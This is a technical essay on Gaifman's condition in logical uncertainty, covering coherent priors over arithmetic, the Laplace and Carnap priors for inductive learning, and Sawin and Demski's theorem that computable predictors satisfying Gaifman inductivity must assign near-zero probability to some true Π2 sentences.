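The instances help even less here than they did with the coin. Since P(Cₙ) is 1 for every n, updating on Cₙ gives P(U given Cₙ) = P(U). A coherent reasoner that starts with probability 0.9 for Con(PA) stays at 0.9 however many instances it conditions on, because it was already certain of them all.

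A predictor, by contrast, has to compute the instances and can learn something from each one. Gaifman inductivity is the form of the condition meant for this kind of learning. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a reasoner's belief in a true Π1 sentence should approach certainty as the examples it has seen approach all examples. For a predictor M, this means that Mₙ(φ) tends to 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ. If M has a coherent limit P, the condition is that P gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1.

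Gaifman's condition implies this, since PA proves every instance of a true Π1 sentence, just as it does for Con(PA). But the condition also applies to formulas whose instances no calculation can settle, so it is stronger than inductivity for Π1 sentences. We can see this by adding every true Π1 sentence to PA as an axiom. The resulting theory still fails to prove some true Π2 sentence, so it has a complete extension that contains the negation of that sentence. If P gives probability 1 to everything in this extension, it is right about every Π1 sentence and still violates the condition. (Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that a limit-computable P cannot avoid errors of this sort, in a report that MIRI released in 2014.)

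### Countable additivity and named objects

Gaifman's condition is different from countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of countably many mutually exclusive outcomes sum to the probability that one of them occurs. Both relate the probability of something infinite to a limit of finite cases. But by the representation theorem, every coherent P corresponds to a countably additive distribution over complete theories, whether or not it satisfies Gaifman's condition.

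By countable additivity, the set of complete theories that contain every instance φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on has probability L. The theories in this set that also contain U together have probability P(U). The rest contain every instance and also "there is an x such that not-φ(x)". Together they have probability L − P(U), which was 0.1 in the coin example. Gaifman's condition requires this probability to be 0 for every φ.

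Hutter and colleagues express the same requirement in terms of models. They call a model separating if, roughly, every universal claim that is false in the model has a counterexample that the language can name. P satisfies Gaifman's condition exactly when the set of separating models has probability 1.

A model is separating if every object in it has a name. Mercier and colleagues use this to explain why the condition came naturally to people working on inductive logic, who usually imagined an endless sequence of named individuals, such as the first swan, the second swan and so on. If these are all the swans there are, "all swans are white" covers nothing beyond its instances.

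Gaifman's condition holds for any countably additive distribution over possible worlds whose only objects are c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. In such a world, "There is an x such that ψ(x)" is true exactly when at least one of ψ(c₀), ψ(c₁), ψ(c₂), ... is true. The set of worlds in which at least one of the first n is true grows with n, and the union of these sets is the set of worlds in which the existential claim is true. By countable additivity, the probability of the claim is the limit of the probabilities of these sets, which is the existential form of Gaifman's condition.

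The argument needs countable additivity as an assumption. Mercier and colleagues state the result for any P that gives probability 1 to every sentence true in all these worlds and is additive over sentences that are never true together. These two requirements are not enough. In de Finetti's lottery, "some ticket wins" has probability 1, but "one of the first n tickets wins" has probability 0 for every n, so this P meets both requirements and violates the condition. Mercier and colleagues' proof relies on a lemma that Gaifman and Snir had proved only for assignments that already satisfy the condition. Hutter and colleagues include the missing assumption and also prove the converse.

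The lottery also shows why countable additivity holds automatically over all models but not over these worlds. In the infinite list "some ticket wins", "ticket 0 does not win", "ticket 1 does not win" and so on, any finite number of sentences are true together in some world where every ticket has a number, but in no such world are they all true. By the compactness theorem, a set of sentences has a model if each of its finite subsets has one, so the whole list has a model, but in that model the winning ticket has no number.

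### Over PA, only the truth satisfies the condition

For arithmetic, the condition is extremely strong. Mercier and colleagues prove that any P that is coherent over PA and satisfies Gaifman's condition gives probability 1 to every sentence true of the ordinary natural numbers and probability 0 to every sentence false of them. They do not assume that every object has a name.

The proof is by induction on the number of unbounded quantifiers at the start of a sentence. Sentences with none contain only bounded quantifiers, as in "every even number between 2 and 100 is a sum of two primes". A finite calculation settles such a sentence, so PA proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false. A coherent P therefore gives it the right probability, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Any other sentence is equivalent to one that starts with unbounded quantifiers and has only bounded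 ones after them. Suppose that P gives the right probability to every sentence that starts with k unbounded quantifiers, and consider a sentence that starts with k + 1. Its instances start with only k, so P gives them all the right probability.

Coherence alone is enough when a single instance determines whether a quantified sentence is true. If "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is true, then ψ(m) is true for some number m. Then P(ψ(m)) = 1, and since ψ(m) implies the existential sentence, that sentence also has probability 1. Similarly, if "for all x, ψ(x)" is false, it has a false instance with probability 0, and since the universal sentence implies that instance, it also has probability 0.

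The other two cases need Gaifman's condition. If "for all x, ψ(x)" is true, every instance has probability 1, so every finite conjunction of instances does too. Coherence alone would permit any probability for the universal sentence, but the condition requires it to be 1. If "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is false, every instance has probability 0, so every finite disjunction of instances does too, and the condition requires the existential sentence to have probability 0. P is therefore right about every sentence with k + 1 quantifiers, and repeating the step extends this to every sentence of arithmetic.

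(Two details differ from the printed version. Mercier and colleagues write a product in the theorem's additivity clause where they need a sum, P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). They also begin the induction at Σ1 sentences, on the grounds that PA proves the true ones. But PA does not refute all the false ones, the negation of Con(PA) being an example, so it is safer to begin with bounded sentences.)

P gives the right answer on the Collatz conjecture, even if the conjecture is independent of PA. Starting from 27, for example, the procedure reaches 1 after 111 steps. This is a bounded sentence, so P gives it probability 1, and also gives probability 1 to "starting from 27, the procedure eventually reaches 1". If every starting number eventually reaches 1, all the instances of the conjecture have probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the conjecture. If some starting number s never reaches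 1, then "s reaches 1 after y steps" has probability 0 for every y. By the condition, "s eventually reaches 1" then has probability 0, and so does the conjecture, which implies it.

So exactly one coherent assignment over PA satisfies the condition, and it gives every arithmetical sentence probability 0 or 1. It is also dogmatic, because it gives the negation of Con(PA) probability 0 although PA does not refute that sentence. Hutter and colleagues note that, in general, P cannot both satisfy Gaifman's condition and give positive probability to every sentence that has a model. They settle for giving positive probability to every sentence that has a separating model, and their own prior does this.

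Tarski's theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic defines this P. A formula defines P if it specifies, for every sentence φ and every n, a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ). If some formula did this, we could write another formula, T, that holds of φ exactly when the fraction specified for n = 2, which is within 1/4 of P(φ), is greater than 1/2. Since P is 1 on true sentences and 0 on false ones, T would hold of exactly the true sentences, which Tarski proved impossible for any formula of arithmetic.

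P is therefore not computable. It isn't limit-computable either, because every limit-computable function is definable by a formula of arithmetic. Coherence alone is much less demanding, since Feferman's way of completing PA gives a coherent, limit-computable P.

In Gaifman and Snir's framework, every possible world has the ordinary natural numbers as its objects, so P gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic from the start. They observe that no formula can define such a P over all sentences, so they judge P's complexity by its values on quantifier-free empirical sentences alone. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability p on each toss, a particular run of k heads and m tails has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ, which a program can compute whenever it can compute p. These values fix the probabilities of all other sentences, though no program can compute all of those probabilities.

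Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic in the language, because the definable part of P covers hardly any arithmetic. They also show that adding empirical symbols to PA does not solve the problem. A coherent P that satisfies the condition may leave the coin's outcome uncertain, but it still assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of pure arithmetic, so no formula defines it.

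How much this matters depends on what the probabilities are for. Gaifman and Snir were interested in uncertainty about the coin, and a statistician who treats mathematics as settled loses little by their choice. In logical uncertainty, the reasoner is unsure about the arithmetic itself, and the condition rules out any such uncertainty.

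## The argument for requiring the condition

Over PA, a coherent reasoner can satisfy Gaifman's condition only by being right about every sentence of arithmetic. That seems far too much to ask of someone who is unsure about arithmetic, but the case for asking it starts from three premises that sound modest:

1. Beliefs about arithmetic are beliefs about the ordinary natural numbers.
2. Of the ordinary numbers, "for all x, φ(x)" says no more than φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, taken together.
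3. A reasoner should be able to become confident of a true law by seeing enough of its instances.

Premises 1 and 2 lead to the condition through countable additivity. If a universal claim U is false of the ordinary numbers, there is a first number at which it fails, so the probability a reasoner gives to U being false should be the sum of the probabilities that it first fails at 0, that it first fails at 1, and so on. Anyone who gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 0.9 must spread the other 0.1 over particular ravens. But someone who gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.9, while being certain of each number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1, cannot assign any of the remaining 0.1 to particular numbers.

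Premise 3 leads to the condition without any mention of models. Let Cₙ be the conjunction of U's first n instances, and let L be the limit of P(Cₙ). As a coherent reasoner sees more instances, its belief in U tends to 1 only if P(U) = L. A commenter on the online post *sphere packing and logical uncertainty* gave the intuition that if you have checked every number up to some large bound and found no exception, you might think the claim probably holds for the rest too.

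### A prior that can learn every law

Hutter and colleagues wanted a prior for machines that reason with uncertain knowledge. Given probabilities for some sentences, the prior should determine what probabilities the machine gives to the others. They wanted these probabilities to agree with what the machine already knows, allow a consistent method of inference, and reduce to ordinary deduction when every probability is 0 or 1. They also wanted them to allow Bayesian learning that converges in the limit, and in particular the confirmation of universal claims, which is their reason for requiring Gaifman's condition.

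They combine it with a principle of the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, that an event of probability 0, singled out in advance, will not happen, so anything that could happen should have a positive probability. The strong form of the principle requires a positive probability for every sentence that has a model, which is the same as non-dogmatism. The weak form requires it only for sentences with a separating model, where every false universal claim has a counterexample that can be named.

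Strong non-dogmatism conflicts with Gaifman's condition. Take a language with a single name, a, and the sentence "a is black, and something is not black". This is true in a world with a black object called a and a white object with no name, so strong non-dogmatism gives it a positive probability. But the sentence can be written as "there is an x such that a is black and x is not black", and its only instance in this language is "a is black and a is not black". That instance is a contradiction, so Gaifman's condition gives the sentence probability 0.

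Hutter and colleagues prove with a short construction that weak non-dogmatism is compatible with the condition. They list all the sentences that have a separating model, choose one such model for each, and give the ith model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. P(φ) is then the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true. The ith sentence on the list is true in the ith model, so its probability is at least 1/(i(i + 1)), which is greater than 0. The condition holds because only separating models have any weight.

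The proof shows that such a prior exists but does not give a practical way to use one. No program can decide which sentences have separating models, and once the language includes arithmetic, no computable sequence of guesses converges to the prior. For this reason, Hutter and colleagues describe an agent that reasons with the prior as fictitious.

The prior's advantage is that it can learn universal claims, meaning that the probability it assigns to a claim tends to 1 as the instances come in. Hutter and colleagues prove that P can learn every universal claim that has a separating model if and only if P satisfies both Gaifman's condition and weak non-dogmatism. So anyone who accepts premise 3 in full generality must also accept Gaifman's condition.

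The proof has one surprising step, since the condition also has to hold for claims that the reasoner need not be able to learn, because no separating model makes them true. Let U be such a claim. It is false in some separating model, so it has a counterexample there with a name, t. Let χ be the sentence not-φ(t). "For all x, φ(x) or χ" is true in that model, so the reasoner can learn it, and the condition holds for it:

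P(U or χ) = lim P(Cₙ or χ) as n → ∞.

U and χ cannot both be true. Once n is large enough for Cₙ to include φ(t), Cₙ and χ cannot both be true either. Subtracting P(χ) from both sides gives P(U) = L.

### Why the condition is not enough

Learning also needs the positive starting probability, and some very natural priors lack it. Suppose that each raven is black with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, and that p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This is Laplace's uniform prior. The probability that the first n ravens are all black is the average of pⁿ over all values of p:

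P(Cₙ) = ∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

This tends to 0 as n grows, and P(U) can't exceed it for any n, so "all ravens are black" has probability 0. As with the reasoner who was certain that a coin was fair, the condition holds, but no number of black ravens will raise belief in the law.

The reasoner does learn about future ravens. After seeing n black ravens, it assigns probability P(Cₙ₊ₘ)/P(Cₙ) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) to the next m all being black.

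| Black ravens seen | Next one black | Next 1,000 all black | All ravens black | All ravens black, with half the initial weight on the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.917 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999999 |

The last column shows the result of fixing this by giving the law a probability of 1/2 at the start and leaving the other half to Laplace's prior. Belief in the law after n black ravens is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1 as n grows. Any other positive starting probability would also bring belief toward 1, though a small one would take longer.

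Rudolf Carnap, who spent much of his career trying to build a logic of induction, ran into the same trouble with a whole family of priors. Suppose there are k kinds of thing, and m of the n individuals seen so far are of a certain kind. Carnap's rule gives the next individual a probability of

(m + λ/k)/(n + λ)

of being of that kind, where λ sets how slowly the reasoner learns. With two kinds and λ = 2, this is Laplace's prior. As λ grows, the reasoner pays less and less attention to what it has seen. For every positive λ, the chance that the next raven breaks an unbroken run of n shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Such chances add up without limit, so an exception is certain to turn up eventually and the law has probability 0. Setting λ to 0 avoids this, but then a single black raven makes the reasoner certain that every raven is black.

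Carnap accepted that universal laws have probability zero in an infinite universe. In 1950 he argued that people who rely on a law need only be confident of its next few instances. An engineer building a bridge needs the laws of mechanics to hold for that bridge, not throughout the universe. Carnap's argument is less convincing in mathematics, where people often want the universal claim itself because it implies other universal claims that no finite number of its instances would imply.

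### Which numbers the reasoner means

A reasoner that works from axioms cannot single out the ordinary numbers, which is a problem for premise 1. The argument that PA has a nonstandard model also applies to any other axioms that are true of the ordinary numbers, even if we take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom.

Higher-order logic can state induction for all properties, not only those that a formula expresses, but in the version that Hutter and colleagues use, this does not exclude nonstandard numbers. That version restricts "all properties" to a limited collection of them, which gives the logic a complete proof system but also allows nonstandard numbers. One of their examples has a next-number operation but no addition or multiplication. Its objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on, together with a separate chain that runs endlessly in both directions. A property B holds of everything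 except one member of the chain, so "for all x, B(x)" is false even though B holds of each of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

They also found that the condition depends on which names the language has. If we add an operator meaning "the only x such that", the phrase "the only x that is not B" names the exception. The condition now covers the new names as well as the numerals, so the model no longer violates it, and seeing B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on no longer guarantees learning. Hutter and colleagues didn't know how to avoid this while keeping the operator, so they left it out of their logic.

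One can reply that the reasoner evidently means the ordinary numbers. A proof is a finite list of sentences, and a program halts only if it stops after a finite number of steps. Someone who seriously thought "finite" might include nonstandard numbers would have to be unsure what a proof is, and could no longer say what an axiom system is.

I think the better way to put the difficulty is that meaning the ordinary numbers is different from knowing what is true of them.

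Suppose a reasoner means the ordinary numbers but doesn't know whether Con(PA) is true of them. A coherent P can represent this doubt only by giving weight to theories that contain the negation of Con(PA), and every model of such a theory is nonstandard. The reasoner need not believe in nonstandard numbers, because these theories are false descriptions of the ordinary numbers that it hasn't ruled out. So premise 1 can be right about what the reasoner means without settling what it should believe.

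### Adding up infinitely many doubts

Mercier and colleagues eventually drop the condition, but they still find it natural to identify a universal claim with its instances, for several reasons. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty remains once every observation has been made. Someone with more practical aims may accept that other objects exist, but want an inductive logic only for those people will encounter. And statisticians define the long-run behaviour of their methods in terms of infinite sequences of observations, so it is unclear how they would manage without such sequences.

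Even if a universal claim means no more than its instances, the step to P(U) = L requires countable additivity over worlds that contain only the ordinary numbers. Hutter and colleagues report that some critics see no good philosophical justification for countable additivity. Others see no need for it, because experience is always finite and only claims about finite amounts of evidence matter in practice.

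A similar objection applies to the ω-rule in logic, which allows one to infer "for all x, φ(x)" from the infinite list φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), .... The rule never leads from truths about the natural numbers to a falsehood, but nobody can carry it out, and adding it to PA would yield every truth of arithmetic. Gaifman's condition is in effect the ω-rule for probabilities, which is why it is so strong over PA. One can accept that the rule is sound without faulting a finite reasoner for not following it.

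Hutter and colleagues answer that results about the limit are usually easier to obtain, and that one can later sharpen them into results about finite evidence. They also think that countable additivity helps in finding good priors for finite use. They give the example of a reasoner that treats each raven's color as an independent fair coin toss. After seeing any number of black ravens, it still gives the next one a probability of 1/2 of being black, and it is certain that a non-black raven exists. They conclude that a prior must take account of quantified sentences even if its user cares only about the next raven.

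That conclusion is too strong, since Laplace's prior gives the law probability 0 and still predicts the next raven very well. A positive probability for the law does guarantee good predictions, because if P(U) is positive then so is L, and the probability of the next instance, P(Cₙ₊₁)/P(Cₙ), tends to L/L = 1. This holds whether or not P(U) equals L, so success in predicting instances is no reason to adopt Gaifman's condition.

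### Checked cases as evidence

Some mathematical patterns hold for a very long time and then fail. The logarithmic integral, li(x), is a smooth estimate of the number of primes up to x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. Up to a billion, the estimate is too high by about 1,700. Computations have confirmed that it is too high at every x from 2 to 10¹⁹. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate is too low infinitely often, although the computations alone might well lead one to conjecture that it is always too high. The earliest failure that mathematicians have located is near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

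Given 10¹⁹ favourable instances of this conjecture, the reasoner in the last column of the ravens table would put the odds in the conjecture's favour at about 10¹⁹ to one. It wrongly treats consecutive numbers like independently drawn ravens. A more careful prior, such as the one Hutter and colleagues construct, also gives some weight to the rival claim that the estimate is too high up to 10³⁰⁰ but too low somewhere beyond it. The two claims agree on every case anyone will ever check, so checking does not change the odds between them.

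None of this refutes premise 3, which concerns true laws and what happens in the limit. Under Gaifman's condition, the probabilities that U first fails at each particular case have a finite sum, so the part of the sum beyond case n shrinks to 0 as n grows. If U is true, the hypotheses that it fails only after case n therefore eventually become improbable compared with U itself. But the condition doesn't limit how many cases this takes, and 10¹⁹ may be far too few.

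Bad predictors can also learn in the limit. For example, a predictor could give every Π1 sentence probability 1 until it finds a counterexample. The probability of every true Π1 sentence would then always be 1, which satisfies Gaifman inductivity. But the predictor would also give the conjecture about primes probability 1 until it had checked more than 10¹⁹ cases. A good predictor must therefore meet other requirements, and it is not obvious that these are compatible with Gaifman's condition. Garrabrant (2015) discussed other requirements for a logical prior in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, and a reader remarked that they were basically the opposite of Gaifman's condition and that intuitions about good priors evidently conflict.

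### Taking arithmetic as given

Gaifman and Snir avoid most of these difficulties by stipulating premises 1 and 2, since their possible worlds differ only in empirical matters such as how a coin lands. In this setting they prove a strong form of premise 3. Suppose a reasoner observes every toss in turn. Then, with probability 1, its belief in each sentence of the language tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. Two reasoners whose priors are definable and give probability 0 to the same sentences will also, with probability 1, come to agree.

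Gaifman and Snir call this an inner justification, because "with probability 1" means according to the reasoner's own prior. Laplace's prior shows why this qualification matters. In a world where every raven is black, belief in the law stays at 0 forever, which doesn't contradict the theorem because Laplace's prior gives that world probability 0. Gaifman and Snir also note that nobody can estimate how long the long run is without further assumptions.

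To be sure of learning a law, then, the reasoner must give it positive probability at the start, and Gaifman and Snir show that no computable prior does this for every law. Their argument extends one of Putnam's. Given a prior that is computable on finite patterns of tosses, we can build a sequence of heads and tails one toss at a time. At each toss, we compute the prior's probability for heads given the sequence so far, and choose heads if this is at most about 1/2 and tails otherwise. A program can generate the sequence, so "the coin follows this sequence" counts as a law. Yet however long the coin has followed the sequence, the prior's probability that the next toss will follow it is at most, say, 0.51. The law therefore has probability 0, and the reasoner does not even learn to predict the next toss.

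A limit-computable prior can do better. Gaifman and Snir construct one that gives a positive probability to every law of the form "for all x, P(x)" that holds in at least one of their worlds, where P(x) is a checkable statement about the tosses. More complicated sentences require more complicated priors, and no definable prior gives a positive probability to the sentence "heads comes up on exactly those tosses whose numbers code true sentences of arithmetic". If one did, we could use it to define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible.

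"Definable" here still refers only to the prior's values on finite patterns of tosses. Mercier and colleagues object to this, citing Putnam's two demands that the language be rich enough for science and that a learning machine be able to use the probabilities. They point out that P has to be definable only on what are essentially the sentences of Carnap's old language without quantifiers, which Putnam wanted to move beyond.

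The objection is fair, but Gaifman and Snir can recover more than it suggests. They prove that if P is computable on finite patterns, it is limit-computable on sentences with one block of quantifiers, such as "every toss comes up heads", and that each further block raises the complexity by one level. P is therefore definable on all sentences up to any fixed level, but not on the whole language at once. Mercier and colleagues consider limiting the language to a fixed level but reject this as draconian, because a computable prior would then cover only sentences with bounded quantifiers. Putnam's learning machine could not use such a prior to assign a probability to even the simplest universal law of arithmetic.

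## Why a computable predictor cannot satisfy it

Over PA, no limit-computable P can be coherent and satisfy Gaifman's condition, because the condition forces P to agree with arithmetical truth. A weaker condition, Gaifman inductivity, requires only that a predictor's probability for each true Π1 sentence, such as Con(PA), tend to 1. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski found in 2013 that if a computable predictor satisfies this weaker condition and respects one simple logical relation, it ends up giving very low probabilities to some true Π2 sentences.

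The result came out of a MIRI workshop in July 2013. Demski had published a limit-computable prior the year before and proposed adding something like Gaifman's condition to it, and Sawin showed that this caused problems. Demski described the result on a mailing list that month, in the thread *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (Laurent, 2013), which had started as a discussion of the prior of Hutter and colleagues. MIRI released Sawin and Demski's report in 2014. In his mailing list message, Demski also sketched the induction on quantifiers for the full condition, which Mercier and colleagues published in 2026.

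### The assumptions

Let M be a predictor, with Mₙ(φ) its probability for φ at stage n and P(φ) the limit of these probabilities. Three assumptions are enough:

1. M is computable, and Mₙ(φ) converges for every sentence φ.
2. P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.
3. P(φ) + P(ψ) ≤ 1 whenever φ is a Π2 sentence and ψ is the Π1 sentence that denies one of its instances.

It follows that for every ε > 0, however small, there is a true Π2 sentence φ with P(φ) ≤ ε.

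As an example of the third assumption, let φ be "this program halts on every input" and ψ be "this program never halts on input 7". These obviously cannot both be true. The phrase in MIRI's abstract is "some plausible coherence properties", but the proof below needs only this coherence assumption. P may break every other rule of probability and need not even assign probability 1 to the theorems of PA.

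### The proof

Every false Π2 sentence has probability 0. Suppose φ is the false sentence "for all x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a machine can check R. Then for some number a, the Π1 sentence "for all y, not R(a, y)" is true. It has probability 1 by the second assumption. Since it contradicts φ, φ has probability 0 by the third.

Now suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a positive limit. Then a Π2 sentence would be true exactly when P(φ) > 0. We can write "P(φ) > 0" out in terms of M:

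there are k and N such that for all n ≥ N, Mₙ(φ) ≥ 1/k.

M is computable, so a machine can check the inequality, and the whole formula has Σ2 form. A Σ2 formula would therefore pick out the true Π2 sentences. This is impossible for much the same reason that no formula of arithmetic picks out all the true sentences. A particular program demonstrates the contradiction.

Call the program Q. It contains a copy of M, and a standard construction due to Stephen Kleene lets it refer to its own code. Let H be the sentence "Q halts on every input". On input N, Q computes M's probability for H at stage N, then stage N + 1, and so on, and halts as soon as it finds a probability below 1/100.

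If Q ran forever on some input N, H would be false, so its probability would tend to 0. But then the probability would drop below 1/100 at some stage after N and Q would halt, a contradiction. So Q halts on every input, and H is true. However, Q halts on input N only if the probability of H is below 1/100 at stage N or later. Since this happens for every N, the probability is below 1/100 at infinitely many stages, and its limit is at most 1/100.

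The same argument works for any other threshold, so we can make the limit as low as we like. If Q instead compares the probability with 1/(N + 1), which is stricter for larger inputs, the limit has to be exactly 0. H is also a fairly short sentence, since Q is only a little longer than M.

Dropping the requirement that the probabilities converge would not help. As long as the third assumption holds approximately at late stages, the probability of H still has to drop below the threshold again and again.

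### A predictor that doubts a program it can watch halting

A very crude predictor meets all three assumptions. It gives every Π1 sentence probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, and 0 after that. It gives every other sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof in PA, and 1 after that. The third assumption holds because PA's theorems are true. If PA proves that a program halts on every input, then "the program never halts on input 7" is false, and the predictor eventually finds the step at which the program halts.

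This predictor starts with probability 0 for H, the claim that Q halts on every input, and keeps it there unless it finds a proof of H. So Q halts immediately on every input unless PA proves H, in which case Q runs forever on all large enough inputs. H is therefore true exactly when PA does not prove it, which makes it a version of Gödel's unprovable sentence. Even if Q is run on a million inputs and halts immediately on each, the predictor will still give H probability 0.

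The predictor is also incoherent. PA proves that H is equivalent to the Π1 sentence "no number codes a proof of H", which has no counterexample, so the predictor gives probability 0 to one of two equivalent sentences and probability 1 to the other. But no fully coherent predictor meets the second assumption.

### Full coherence makes the combination impossible

Suppose P is the limit of a predictor M, is coherent over PA, and gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. Then P gives probability 1 to everything that follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences, since each proof uses only finitely many of those sentences.

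We can now repeat the short proof that no coherent P is computable. That proof used a program that estimates P(φ) and prints "yes" if the estimate is above one half and "no" otherwise, and a sentence S equivalent to "the program prints 'no' when given S". The new difficulty is that P is only the limit of M's outputs, so the program cannot determine when its estimate is good.

To get around this, we give the program a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts. For N = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the program queries the oracle on whether M's probability for S will ever move more than 1/8 away from its value at stage N. The oracle can answer this because an ordinary program can search for such a move and halt if it finds one. Since the probabilities converge, the answer is eventually "no". The program uses the value at that stage as its estimate,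 which is within 1/8 of P(S).

PA cannot always verify this program's output, because it cannot always verify the oracle's "no" answers. But each correct "no" amounts to a true Π1 sentence, so PA plus the true Π1 sentences can verify the whole run. If the program prints "no", this stronger theory proves S, so P(S) = 1, and the program should have printed "yes". If it prints "yes", the theory refutes S, so P(S) = 0, and it should have printed "no". So no predictor can be both coherent in the limit and Gaifman inductive.

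With a small change, the argument produces a Π1 sentence to which a coherent predictor assigns a badly wrong probability. The oracle program now prints a number from 1 to 100. It searches for a stage N after which M's probabilities for "the program prints 1" through "the program prints 100" never move by more than 1/1000, then prints the number with the lowest probability at stage N.

PA proves that the program prints at most one number, so the hundred limits add up to at most 1, and the smallest of them is at most 0.01. The number k that the program prints may not have the smallest limit, but allowing for errors of 1/1000 in both directions, its limit is at most 0.012. Let C be the Π1 sentence "after stage N, none of the hundred probabilities moves by more than 1/1000". C is true, and PA proves that if C is true, then the program prints k. So P(C) is at most 0.012.

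A predictor with a coherent limit therefore gives a probability of about one in a hundred, forever, to a true statement about how steady its own probabilities are. We can make this probability as close to 0 as we like by giving the program more numbers to choose from.

### The list of incompatible demands

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) collects seventeen desiderata for reasoning under logical uncertainty and reports two conflicts, involving four of them in total.

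| Desideratum | What it asks | First conflict | Second conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computable approximability | A program computes the probabilities and refines them over time | yes | yes |
| 2. Coherence in the limit | The probabilities approach a coherent assignment | yes | only in a very weak form |
| 6. Non-dogmatism | No extreme probability without a basis in proof | no | yes |
| 13. Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a true Π1 sentence approaches certainty | yes | yes |

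They state both conflicts without proof. The oracle argument establishes the first. The second, which they credit to Sawin and Demski, follows from the version of Q that drives the probability of H to 0. PA does not refute H, because H is true, so a limit of 0 is an extreme belief with no basis in proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain desideratum 6 as the demand that a reasoner's probabilities not get stuck at 0 or 1 on statements that lack a proof or disproof. If we apply this to the limiting probabilities and take "proof" to mean a proof in PA, it conflicts directly with desideratum 13, whether or not the reasoner is computable. This is because Gaifman inductivity requires the probability of Con(PA) to converge to 1, and PA does not prove Con(PA).

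Sawin and Demski's theorem is more informative than that because it needs only a mild kind of non-dogmatism, that no true sentence ends up with probability 0. An uncomputable P can combine this with coherence and Gaifman inductivity by giving every true sentence probability 1. No computable predictor can meet all three conditions, even if coherence is weakened to the fragment in the third assumption.

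### An earlier theorem with a similar shape

In August 2013, Demski wrote to the mailing list that they were still unsure whether the result was new. The obvious place to look for an earlier version is Theorem 3.7 of Gaifman and Snir. It concerns the Π2 sentence that a coin lands heads on exactly the tosses whose numbers code true sentences of arithmetic. Every definable prior assigns this sentence probability 0.

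Gaifman and Snir's result differs from Sawin and Demski's theorem. Their sentence describes a possible sequence of coin tosses, whereas H is a truth of pure arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir's priors give every such truth, including H, probability 1 from the start, so none of them is the limit of a computable predictor. Their one sentence also works against all definable priors, while Sawin and Demski's theorem needs a new H for each predictor.

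A remark elsewhere in Gaifman and Snir's paper comes closer, anticipating the method of the proof but not the theorem. Since their priors are always right about arithmetic, "P(φ) > 1/2" defines truth for arithmetical sentences. If one of these priors were limit-computable on Σ2 sentences, it would define Σ2 truth more simply than is possible. The proof about Π2 sentences uses "P(φ) > 0" for the same purpose, but requires P to be right only about Π1 sentences.

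### Giving up computability

Because no computable predictor can satisfy the condition, Marcus Hutter was willing to give up computability. Replying to Demski in the thread that Laurent had started, he called the prior he had developed with colleagues "a theoretical gold standard to approximate and aim at". He compared it with Ray Solomonoff's universal method for predicting sequences, which no program can compute either. He conceded that his prior is much worse in this respect, since Solomonoff's method is at least limit-computable and his prior is not even definable in arithmetic. But he thought its greater power at induction made up for this.

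Hutter also said that the prior was meant to model induction, not uncertainty about true but unprovable statements. Someone who is unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 should treat the axioms of PA as universal hypotheses and individual sums as data, and the probability of the axioms will then tend to 1. This position is consistent, but it leaves out most of what makes logical uncertainty hard. A mathematician who wonders about the Collatz conjecture usually doesn't doubt the axioms, but once the prior gives the axioms probability 1, it also gives the conjecture probability 0 or 1.

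A reasoner who wants only coherence and Gaifman inductivity can give up much less. Feferman's way of completing PA also works if we start from PA plus all the true Π1 sentences and use a halting oracle. Replacing the oracle with improving guesses puts one limit inside another:

P(φ) = lim lim g(φ, s, t), first as t → ∞ and then as s → ∞,

where g is computable. This P is definable in arithmetic. But each term of the outer sequence is itself a limit that no program can recognise when it gets there, so we learn even less from any particular output than we do from a limit-computable predictor.

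### Accepting disbelief in some Π2 truths

Another possibility is to keep Gaifman inductivity and accept the trouble with sentences like H. The loss is arguably small, because the theorem guarantees trouble only for rather contrived sentences about programs that run the predictor on a claim about themselves. It does not imply that the predictor will go wrong on the twin prime conjecture, which is also a Π2 sentence, or on a claim that an ordinary program halts on every input.

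Nothing distinguishes the contrived sentences from the rest. Programmers would like to check statements such as "This program halts on every input", but when the probability of such a statement is close to 0, they can't tell whether the program or the predictor is at fault. A predictor of this sort also can't be fully coherent. Demski counted the low probabilities among the "bad results" that made the condition look like a mistake, and he did not propose a predictor that assigns them.

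### Speaking only of simpler sentences

The theorem does not apply to a language without Π2 sentences. If the language contains only Π1 and Σ1 sentences and combinations of them using "and", "or" and "not", a predictor can treat each Π1 sentence as true until it finds a counterexample, and derive the other probabilities from these. In the limit it gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0, so it is coherent and satisfies Gaifman inductivity.

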